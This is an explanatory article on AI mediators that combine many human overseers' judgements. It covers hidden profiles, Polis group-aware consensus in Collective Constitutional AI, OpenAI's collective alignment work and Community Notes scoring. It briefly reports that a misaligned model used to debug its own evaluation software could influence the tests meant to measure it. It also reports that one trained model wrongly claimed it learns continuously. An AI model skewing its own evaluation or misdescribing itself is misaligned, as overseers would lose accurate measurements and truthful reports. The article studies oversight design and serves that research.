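# AI mediators that combine the judgements of many human overseers

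## How a group oversees an AI system, and what a mediator does

An AI mediator is an AI system that takes in the views of a group's members and helps them reach a joint decision. Nearly all current mediators are large language models, which are programs trained on text to read and write prose. Researchers have developed mediators mainly for politics, where they can summarise what citizens wrote to a public consultation, draft a statement for citizens to vote on, or chair their discussion. People who must judge an AI system together could use the same tools.

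Suppose a company has trained a new model, and nine reviewers must decide whether the company may release it. None of them has read all the evidence. One reviewer studied the hacking tests and found that the model can break into ordinary business software, but only after many hours of unbroken work. Another studied the monitoring system, which catches such attempts in chat sessions but which nobody has tested on overnight jobs. A third read the launch plan, which lets customers leave the model running overnight. The other six read about other risks and found nothing alarming. Based only on what each of them knows, all nine would vote to release. But the three findings together undermine the case for release, because a customer could leave the model running long enough to break into business software, and nobody knows whether the monitoring system would catch it.

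Each of the nine is an overseer, a person whose judgement ought to settle what an AI system may do, say or become. Together they make an oversight decision, which is a group's binding answer to a question about an AI system, such as whether to release it or which rule it must follow. To combine their votes, they need an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns individual votes, ratings or rankings into one result. Here all nine votes are the same, so a simple majority, a unanimity requirement and a veto for any single objector would all lead to release. Changing the rule would not help, so the nine have to share their information before they vote.

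Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, and groups do badly at it. Across 65 studies that *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites, groups talked more about facts that everyone already had than about facts that only one member had, and they found the right answer far less often than groups with complete information. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked groups of five to pick one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With a point added for each good fact and subtracted for each bad one, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the experimenters divided the facts so that Myloria scored 3 on every member's own sheet and Eldoron only 1 or 2. After ten minutes of discussion without help, 31% of groups chose Eldoron, about the rate expected by chance.

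Actual release decisions also divide the evidence among reviewers. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released in February 2026, three teams tested for dangerous capabilities and summarised their findings in a report. A fourth team criticised the report, and two people, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, decided which safety standard the model required. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group similarly recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The nine reviewers are a simplification, because neither company decides by a vote of equals. Oversight also involves more than release decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one layer in a larger system of risk management, on the grounds that it cannot deal with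 every risk.

### From nine reviewers to a thousand

Nine people can resolve their difficulty by reading one another's reports, or by asking a competent chair to read all nine. A company might want many more people, such as testers from many trades and languages, or members of the public when the question is which rule a model must follow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that experiments with their mediator used groups of at most five, a size at which human mediators are still competitive. They think a person could not combine twenty opinions, let alone a thousand.

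That is surely too strong for a group of twenty, but it is about right for a thousand. Reading a thousand reports of 400 words each takes about 27 hours at 250 words a minute, and comparing them is harder. Nine reports contain 84 possible sets of three, while a thousand contain about 166 million, and a danger like the one in the overnight jobs may appear in only one of those sets. If the reviewers then comment on the draft conclusion, the reading and comparing start again. Splitting the thousand into a hundred tables of ten, each with its own human facilitator, is possible but expensive. Alsobay and colleagues found that professional facilitators in the United States typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day, so a hundred would charge $150,000 to $300,000 for each day of discussion.

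A language model can take in that much text, but somebody must then check what it did with it. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI work they could not check unaided. A mediator might be such a method if it helps a thousand people supervise a powerful model, but its own output is also AI work that none of them can check unaided. Tessler and colleagues argue that civic deliberation has this problem, because a reader who receives a statement distilled from 1,000 opinions cannot easily tell whether the system invented some of them.

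Mediator bias and steering are separate faults. Mediator bias is a consistent difference between what a mediator reports or produces and what its inputs support, whether or not anyone intended it. Steering is a change in the group's decision that comes from the mediator and not from the members' own reasons. Bias may not lead to steering, because the group might have made the same decision anyway. Steering can also result from a single error, which is not a bias because it is not consistent.

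In the assessment of Opus 4.6, for example, the mediators were people. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling, and reported that none believed it met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had at first chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic went back to those five to clarify, and one never directly answered the question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged the reported result inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

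METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of them. It also agreed, on other evidence, that the risk was very low. The follow-ups therefore don't amount to steering. But questioning only the worrying answers can only reduce their number, so a mediator that always did this would be biased in the sense just given. An AI mediator that habitually asked dissenters whether they were sure could bias the count in this way across a thousand people in an afternoon.

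### The jobs a mediator may take on

Published lists of such jobs vary in length. *Agora* (2026) credits the researcher McKinney with identifying 11 uses of AI across the stages of a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people who meet to develop recommendations on a public question. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) used 12 task descriptions in a survey, including fact-checking and translation. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) discusses five roles and raises a question about bias for each, such as whether the AI translates some languages better than others. It helps overseers to sort the jobs by what reviewers no longer see for themselves when a machine does the work.

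- Choosing what members see. The mediator decides which reports or comments reach which reviewer, and in what order. Reviewers lose sight of whatever it held back, and usually of the fact that it held anything back.
- Drafting options. The mediator writes the resolutions on the ballot, or a group statement, meaning a text that expresses what the members can jointly endorse. What drops out of view is the option that it never wrote. "Release, but without overnight jobs" might win easily if it were on the list.
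- Summarising. Reviewers no longer see the original wording, or the finding that only one person made. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, warn that summaries by language models often under-represent minority viewpoints. In a hidden profile the decisive fact is by construction a minority viewpoint.
- Predicting votes. Instead of asking every member about every draft, the mediator uses a reward model, a model trained to predict how much a person would like or endorse a given text. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, the system that Tessler and colleagues discuss, selects statements this way. Reviewers lose sight of the ballots cast in their names, and so cannot object to a wrong one.
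- Weighting votes. Some ratings may count for more than others, because the rater is an expert or because the system uses bridging, which ranks an item by its support among people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, is the best-known case of bridging. Members can no longer tell how much their own vote counted.
- Leading discussion. A facilitator prompts quiet members, keeps time and sums up. Alsobay and colleagues separate process interventions of this kind from content interventions, in which the facilitator adds a judgement or a recommendation of its own. Either way the group loses sight of the discussion it would have had otherwise, including any line of argument that the facilitator cut short.
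- Speaking for absent members. An AI representative states what a person would say if he or she were present. The others cannot see whether the person would really have said it, and the absent member misses the arguments that might have changed his or her mind.

One system often does more than one of these. The Habermas Machine drafts statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and then applies a fixed aggregation rule to the predictions. Tessler and colleagues treat each stage as a separate possible source of unfairness. The rule is the easiest to inspect because anyone can read it. The predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. If the drafts leave out a member's view, accurate predictions and a fair rule do not help that member.

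Reviewers can also repair some of these losses more easily than others. Each reviewer can compare a summary with his or her own report, and a thousand such comparisons cover everything that went in. Omissions are harder to catch when the mediator drafts options, because no reviewer has a copy of the missing option to check against.

### Fishkin's trilemma

Most proposals for AI mediation start from a problem in democratic theory that the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. He argues that institutions that achieve two of three democratic goals tend to lose the third. The goals are political equality, where every voice counts the same; participation, where as many people as possible take part; and deliberation, where participants think the question through.

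A national election gives everyone an equal vote, but when millions vote, nobody has much reason to study the issues. Open meetings and online forums let anyone join a discussion, but the people who turn up are unrepresentative. A citizens' assembly chosen by lot can combine equality with careful discussion, but it leaves out nearly everyone. Enríquez and colleagues put the typical size at 50 to 200 people. The trilemma is a generalisation about existing institutions, not a theorem. Fishkin thinks that money and organisation could overcome it. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed a national holiday on which the state pays voters to deliberate in small groups.

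Overseeing a system as a group also takes time. Tessler and colleagues begin with the American algorithm for allocating donor kidneys, which patients, advocates and experts spent 20 years remaking through public consultation. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, which weighs ten variables.

The hope is that AI will lower these costs enough to achieve all three goals at once. Enríquez and colleagues name three jobs that now need staff but that AI could do cheaply: prompting people to reflect, summarising and grouping what they write, and moderating their exchanges. They also report that the price of a given quality of AI output has fallen about tenfold a year. If AI did these jobs, each additional participant would add computing costs rather than staff costs. *Habermolt* (2026) objects that human attention remains the limit, because participants must still read, write and come back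 as the discussion moves on, however fast the mediator is. It therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which would allow more participation but give up some of what deliberation was supposed to mean.

The trilemma between participation, deliberation and equality applies only partly to AI oversight. Participation and deliberation do conflict, because nine reviewers who talk at length miss what everyone else knows, while a thousand who only vote never pool their evidence. Equality is important when the public sets the rules for a model that everyone uses. But when the question is whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, a virologist's answer should count for more than a lawyer's, and giving it more weight violates no democratic principle.

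### How far the evidence carries over

Few systems yet place an AI mediator among the people who oversee AI. Two papers in the oversight literature come closest. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies techniques from human mediation to disagreements between AI experts, whose reasoning a weaker judge must evaluate. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines the partial judgements of human specialists on tasks beyond any one of them. A specialist who cannot name the right answer can often rule out a wrong one, and the method combines these judgements with a statistical formula rather than an AI mediator.

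The evidence on mediators therefore comes mostly from political deliberation, fact-checking on social media, and budgeting in which residents choose public projects to fund. One difference between these settings and model review is expertise. Civic mediators work with people whose opinions matter because they are citizens, while a review team consists of specialists who may be unable to follow one another's reports. Evidence that a mediator can find wording everybody accepts does not show that it can tell which line of a biology report is relevant to a hacking test.

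The stakes also differ. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), the experiment closest to the nine reviewers' situation, gave three strangers different facts about three job candidates and offered each of them a $1.50 bonus if the group chose correctly. The severe risks that OpenAI assesses under its *Frontier Governance Framework* include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. People with careers and a launch date at stake may withhold or slant information, which strangers in an online chat have no reason to do.

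Córdova and colleagues caution that their task had a correct answer and that many real decisions do not. A release decision involves both kinds of question. Whether the model can break into business software has a correct answer, but how much risk is worth running does not, or at least not one that test results can supply. This difference affects which studies are relevant. Research on civic mediators often scores a system by how warmly participants endorse what it wrote, which is reasonable when the aim is a text that people can live with but a poor measure for matters of fact. That all nine reviewers endorsed the release, for example, does not show that they were right about what the model can do.

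A model that mediates among overseers may itself be involved in the case they are judging, unlike a model that summarises residents' comments on a bus route. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. It acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its makers did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it this way. Anthropic judged the risk insignificant for this model, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous aims, though that finding may have relied in part on the same software.

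## Public votes turned into rules for AI models

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into technology, asked roughly 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave, then trained a language model on the answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) say they believe this was the first language model trained on principles from the public. Staff and a statistical program turned the votes into rules with little help from AI. The paper describes each step, so readers can see which ones language models have since taken over.

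The team built on Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written list of principles, called the constitution. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle from the list, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". Many of these choices then guide further training. Anthropic had compiled the constitution for its Claude models from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the experiment, the list would come from the public's votes instead.

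### From 1,127 statements to 275

A survey firm recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The team could not match the sample by race because the firm's tools did not track it. The team also admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter attracted spam. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of ChatGPT takes far less interest than discussing generative AI in the past month, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in the subject.

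Participants voted using Polis, an open-source web application that shows one short statement at a time and lets users agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes, they could add their own statements for others to vote on. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

The team started the list with 21 seed statements of its own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, because people in pilots without seeds were often confused about what to write. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference to the outcome, but the finished constitution gives some reason for doubt. At least nine of the 21 seeds reappear in it, alone or merged with participants' statements, so about one principle in eight contains an idea that staff supplied. Nobody overrode the voters, who approved those ideas, but their role was to ratify the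 ideas rather than propose them.

Moderators then cut the list to 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant statements, but reworded statements instead of deleting them where possible. Most of this was routine, but deciding what was relevant took judgement. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. A model that can send email could report illegal activity, and a company might want the public's view on whether it should.

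### How Polis measures agreement across groups

The team ranked the 275 statements by Polis's group-aware consensus score rather than by total votes, which could have let a large faction outvote a small one. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the software calculates the score.

The first step is to build a table called the vote matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. A cell holds 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Nobody votes on everything, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. In Anthropic's experiment, 38,252 votes filled at most 14% of a table with 1,002 rows and 275 columns.

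The software then turns the table into a two-dimensional map by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the rows differ most. People who voted alike end up close together. Someone with few votes has a row made up mostly of averages, and would sit near the middle of the map whatever their opinions. Polis therefore drops anyone with fewer than seven votes and moves the others outwards. It multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements that person voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, that factor is 2.7.

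Next, an algorithm called k-means divides the people on the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people best. (Community Notes instead places people on a continuous scale.) Anthropic's voters fell into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.

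Finally, the software estimates the chance that a random member of group g would agree with statement s:

P(g, s) = (agree votes in g + 1) / (all votes in g + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted. The group-aware consensus score is the product of these estimates over all the groups. Here are two invented statements:

| Statement | Group A (98 votes) | Group B (48 votes) | Total support | Score |
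|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should always obey the user | 96 agree, so 97/100 = 0.97 | 9 agree, so 10/50 = 0.20 | 105 of 146 (72%) | 0.97 × 0.20 = 0.19 |
| The AI should ask before spending the user's money | 69 agree, so 70/100 = 0.70 | 34 agree, so 35/50 = 0.70 | 103 of 146 (71%) | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

A simple count would put the obedience rule narrowly first. Group-aware consensus puts it far behind, because most of group B rejects it.

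*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of how companies set rules for models, objects that Collective Constitutional AI is still a kind of majority rule. This is partly right. A group united against a statement can block it, however small the group, but only if the software recognises it as a group. If one person in eight in each of the two groups objects to a statement, it scores 0.875 × 0.875, or 0.77, which was enough to enter the public's constitution. A few specialists who know of a danger that others have missed could easily be scattered across the groups in this way.

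The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. With two groups, a statement needed about 85% support in each to get into the constitution, while with five, the same cut-off would require about 94% in each. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, warns in *Group Informed Consensus* that the score can vary significantly with the groups. It accepts in *Opinion Group* that there is no single right way to detect them.

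An outsider may not be able to reproduce the groups that Polis found. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each and concluded that the votes alone are not enough to reproduce the groups in Polis's exported results. One reason is that the software starts each calculation from the previous one as votes arrive, so the result depends partly on earlier calculations. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting closes. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and their calculations, so others can at least test how much would have changed with a different grouping.

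### From scores to principles

Group-aware consensus ranks statements but does not determine how many should become rules. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the public's highest-scoring statements until those also contained 95. The lowest score included was 0.723, slightly above the median of 0.70. The team sensibly wanted a list of similar length so that training would work without changes, but this meant that the length of Anthropic's document determined how much agreement the public's rules needed.

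Statements on which the groups disagreed fell below the cutoff for inclusion. These included one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The public's constitution therefore contains no rule on that conflict, and the model's behaviour there depends on the rest of its training. Huang and colleagues take the generally high agreement as a sign of common ground. But they acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it, and few voters would reject "AI should be respectful".

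Three members of the team then looked for duplicates independently and settled their differences by discussion. Merging duplicates changes how much weight an idea gets, because an idea that appears in five principles can influence training more often than one that appears once. It also produces sentences that nobody voted on. The team combined "AI should be easily understandable" with a statement asking for clear and concise answers. That merger is harmless, but a voter can agree with only half of a merged sentence.

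Participants had voted on sentences of the form "The AI should...", but the training method needed instructions of the form "Choose the response that...". The team changed the wording as little as it could, though the new form still turns a prohibition into a comparison. For example, "The AI should never be harmful to anyone" became part of a principle to choose the response that is "least harmful". If both responses are harmful, the model learns to prefer the less harmful one.

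### What the trained model did differently

The public's constitution had 75 principles and Anthropic's had 58, and about half of the concepts appeared in both. The public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. It had less on the long-term risks of AI. The last fifteen principles in Anthropic's constitution were mostly about threats to humanity or a model's desire for power, self-preservation or an identity of its own. The public's constitution had principles against controlling humans and threatening humanity, but none about self-preservation.

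The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model, 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The standard model led on harmlessness by 22 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, and this lead was only just statistically significant. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. It matched the political opinions of every group of Americans slightly less well than the standard model, by two to three percentage points, probably because it more often declined to give opinions.

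Some individual answers show effects that voters may not have intended. When the team asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to take a view. The public's model refused to write a very scary story about death, in line with a principle that favours the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model said that it was designed to learn continuously and became smarter with more data, while the standard model correctly answered that it did not learn from new experiences. One of the public's principles favours responses that show learning and improvement, and it seems to have outweighed several that call for truthfulness. The team had not asked participants how to settle such conflicts.

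These answers suggest that the constitution influenced the model, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely the model followed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated this for a model trained with Constitutional AI. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a vote to govern a model, because even a fair count is of little use if the model does not follow the result.

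### OpenAI's collective alignment

In 2023 OpenAI awarded ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". One of the funded projects, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), ranked participants' responses by their level of support in the demographic group that agreed with them least, then had a language model draft policy clauses from the top-ranked responses. In January 2024, as Silicon Republic reported, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to gather public views on its models' behaviour and put them into practice.

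The team's main result so far concerns the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English, about a third of them in the United States. Each person read five to 20 prompts on which people's values differ, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking, rather than voting on rules. Models wrote both the prompts and the responses, which served much the same purpose as Anthropic's seed statements.

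Participants never saw the Model Spec itself, so OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model it built to rank the same four responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affected that reading. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training and not from the Spec.

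OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into amendments. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec, and the ranker tested which changes brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. However, only the automated version could process explanations from a million people. It uses the same ranker to find the disagreements and to approve the changes, so the approval step can fail to catch the ranker's earlier mistakes.

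OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It probably could have, because 685 of them returned for a later study.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred some and set others aside on principle or because they were not feasible. The adopted changes included new wording on political content, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces. OpenAI held back on politically tailored content and erotica. It reasoned that permissive rules might allow large-scale political manipulation, and that participants had judged single responses without weighing issues like children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. It also warned that the public is less likely to change the rules that rank highest in the Spec.

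### When language models do the merging

At OpenAI, language models now do much of what Anthropic's staff did by hand. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used another part of the same study, in which participants rated and wrote criteria for a good response to each prompt. Language models removed criteria that they classed as unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, leaving about 15,000 for 986 prompts. A model-assisted process with human review then reworded the criteria, merged overlapping ones, and kept up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

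Hitzig and colleagues published both the full and short lists of criteria, so anyone can check what the process removed. One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. On the full list, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the Islamic context that explains the practice. The short list has neither criterion, so it doesn't show that they conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant perspectives among participants, and that a model's quirks can affect what it treats as ambiguous or redundant.

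They also tested whether the criteria predict what people prefer. In a new study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria in slightly more than 60% of individual comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one, the full lists of criteria put 75% of pairs in the same order as the combined ranking, and the short lists 76%. So the short lists predict the crowd's average preference about as well as the full lists do. But this result would barely change if the short lists left out a criterion that only a few people cared about.

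OpenAI presents these lists as a tool for diagnosis and research, not as rules that its models must follow. The steps would be the same if it did use them as rules, and models could do more of those steps. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes work by the Computational Democracy Project and Anthropic on using language models to summarise Polis conversations, including how different groups voted. Current models could also easily moderate conversations and write seed statements. But how much agreement a rule needs is a question of authority, which a model can't settle by reading more.

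### Who has the final say

Oversight decisions are binding, and the participants' judgements did not bind either company. Anthropic told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but the company decided how large that part was. It trained a research model on the public's constitution, and later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. OpenAI's reviewers likewise chose which amendments to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update* observes that companies can more readily adopt public input that fits their existing values. When people already agree with a company about 80% of the time and the company can refuse the rest, it gives up little by consulting them.

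Neither company claims to have handed over control. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a short policy summary, acknowledges that a small number of developers mainly set the values of AI models, and presents the experiment as a way to explore alternatives. OpenAI says that its reviewers must consider risks that do not show up in participants' rankings, and that consequential changes need more deliberation and expert advice. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes collective alignment as a public feedback mechanism that helps keep humanity in control of AI.

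The argument about hidden risks is good when the company knows something the public does not, such as how people have tried to misuse a model. It would justify a delay while participants hear the evidence and vote again, but not leaving the second decision to the company as well. OpenAI has not described a second vote.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, offer a different reason not to make such results binding. They argue that a group has no collective will apart from the procedure used to find it, so the output of any one procedure should guide a decision without dictating it. Polis scores change with the number of groups, which supports their argument. But the argument applies to any institution that might use the software, and it gives a company no special claim to decide.

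Others want to move the decision elsewhere. The Collective Intelligence Project calls its efforts to bring collective input into AI development "alignment assemblies", and *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* describes the work with Anthropic as one pilot. Proposals from 2026 go further. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put community assemblies and global deliberation at the centre of international AI governance, published a white paper in July and then sent out recommendations for the next UN dialogue on the subject. *6-Pack of Care*, by Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang and the researcher Caroline Green, starts at the local level. It proposes small AI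 systems that a community can inspect, correct and switch off, as a complement to the alignment of frontier models.

These are plans and campaigns, and none yet gives an assembly power over a laboratory's model. An independent assembly with that power would answer the objection about the final say. Somebody would still have to write the seed statements, set the cut-off and merge the duplicates, and if the laboratory's own model did this, the laboratory would keep some influence over the result.

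## How Community Notes measures agreement across opposing views

Polis sorts voters into groups and multiplies the groups' support so that a large faction can't outvote a small one. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, pursues the same aim without sorting people into groups. Contributors write short notes correcting misleading posts, other contributors rate them, and a formula estimates how much of each note's support comes from the raters' political sympathies. Only the remaining support counts towards showing the note to the public.

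This form of bridging rests on the idea that a note is more likely to be good if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, because shared loyalty cannot easily explain their agreement. This counters partisanship, but not ignorance that everyone shares. The nine reviewers who would all vote to release a dangerous model, because none had seen the others' findings, would give the release a very high bridging score.

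X, then called Twitter, started the programme in 2021 as Birdwatch and opened it to the general public in October 2022. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter et al., 2026) lists Meta, TikTok and Google as later adopters of similar systems. Meta's *Community Notes* page says the company now relies on contributors instead of outside fact-checking organisations, a change it made in the United States in 2025. By mid-2025, Meta's programme had 70,000 contributors and about 15,000 notes, of which it had published about 6%. TikTok's programme had more than 80,000 contributors. Researchers concentrate on X because it publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can recompute its decisions.

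### The life of a note

A note is usually one or two sentences with links to sources, such as a news report or official statistics. Contributors need a verified phone number and must rate other people's notes before writing their own. AI now writes some notes too. At first, only other contributors can see a new note, and they rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. They can choose which notes to rate, and X also asks for ratings through notifications and a feed of notes that need them.

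The software recalculates each note's score as ratings arrive. A high score puts the note on the post for everyone to see, and a very low one marks it as not helpful. Notes with scores in between have the status "Needs More Ratings". The name is misleading, because a note can collect hundreds of ratings and keep this status if the raters are divided. Selvam and colleagues found that, of the 1.85 million notes written on X by January 2025, 7.9% had the status helpful, 4.0% not helpful and 88.1% needing more ratings. The software locks a note's status after two weeks, so most notes end up neither accepted nor rejected.

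The only automatic effect of a note is to add information to a post. Neither X nor Meta automatically reduces the reach of a post that has received one, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025).

### The scoring model

The software turns each rating into a number: 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. It then looks for the values that best predict those numbers in this equation, where u stands for a rater (a user) and n for a note:

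predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful. In X's data it is about 0.17.
- i_u, the rater's intercept, is how generous rater u is compared with other raters.
- i_n, the note's intercept, is how helpful people find note n after the software has allowed for everything else in the equation. This is the note's score.
- f_u is the rater's position on a line that runs from negative to positive.
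- f_n is the note's position on the same line. A note near zero appeals equally to both ends.

The product f_u · f_n is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software infers these positions from the ratings, without being given anyone's politics, so two people who keep rating the same notes alike end up close together. Meta likewise tells its contributors that people's ratings are one clue to whether they hold different views. Selvam and colleagues report that on X the line typically corresponds to political orientation. They warn that extra dimensions might lead the software to bridge differences in tone or humour instead.

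All of these values are unknown at the start. The software begins with guesses and adjusts them step by step to make the following total as small as possible, adding it up over the ratings that people actually gave:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + λ_i (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²)

The first term is the squared error, as in ordinary least squares. The other two are the regularisation, a penalty on large values that keeps a few ratings from producing extreme estimates. X set λ_i at 0.15 and λ_f at 0.03, so the penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a position of the same size. If either could explain a pattern of ratings, the fit favours position, so the software attributes a note's support to general helpfulness only where the raters' viewpoints explain that support poorly.

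This technique, matrix factorisation, became famous as a way of recommending films. A film service uses the whole predicted rating to estimate what a particular customer will enjoy. Community Notes instead discards the personal terms and judges the note by i_n and f_n. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic test in which a note appears only if i_n is above 0.40 and f_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The software also drops raters whose ratings match the notes' final status less than two thirds of the time.

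### Two notes with 80% support

In a simplified example of how the formula treats a majority, μ is 0.2, every rater's intercept is zero, and there is no regularisation. Ten people rate each of two notes, and each rater's position is either +0.5 or −0.5.

| Note | Helpful ratings at +0.5 | Helpful ratings at −0.5 | Total support | i_n | f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.3 | 1 | Not shown |
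| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | Shown |

For note A, the equation has to produce 1 for the eight supporters and 0 for the two opponents:

0.2 + i_n + 0.5 f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − 0.5 f_n = 0

Adding the two lines gives 0.4 + 2 i_n = 1, so i_n = 0.3. Subtracting the second from the first gives f_n = 1. With these values, note A fails both parts of the test. For note B, no values can match every rating, because people at the same position disagree. The best fit matches the average rating on each side, which is 0.8 on both. This gives f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.6, so note B passes.

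The number of people on each side does not affect this calculation. If 800 people at +0.5 had rated note A helpful and the same two had objected, its score would still be 0.3, so its supporters cannot raise it by recruiting more people like themselves. With regularisation, numbers matter somewhat, because more ratings outweigh the penalty.

A note can also pass the basic test when most raters on one side did not find it helpful. For example, if 85% of one side and 36% of the other rate a note helpful, i_n is 0.405 and f_n is 0.49, so the note passes. X has added checks to this test, including a minimum of four Helpful ratings from each side.

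This formula would be difficult to use for AI oversight for two reasons. First, nine reviewers deciding on one release have no long history of rating the same things, so the software could not place them on a line. A company with several hundred testers who rate thousands of one another's findings could use the formula, but the line would reflect whatever divided those testers most, which might be their attitude to risk or their taste in writing. Second, the formula does not account for expertise. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and they propose a version that takes the quality of raters into account. AI oversight would need some such change for questions that only specialists can judge.

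### How often the formula gets it wrong

The formula's errors on X are hard to measure because nobody knows which notes are truly helpful or which raters are honest. Truong and colleagues therefore simulated notes and raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and bias, and each rater a true generosity and bias. The raters then rated notes according to these values, with some randomness, in proportions that matched the ratings on X. The researchers ran X's code on these ratings and compared the notes it published with those it would have published using the true values. Most of their datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, which is less than 1% of all possible ratings.

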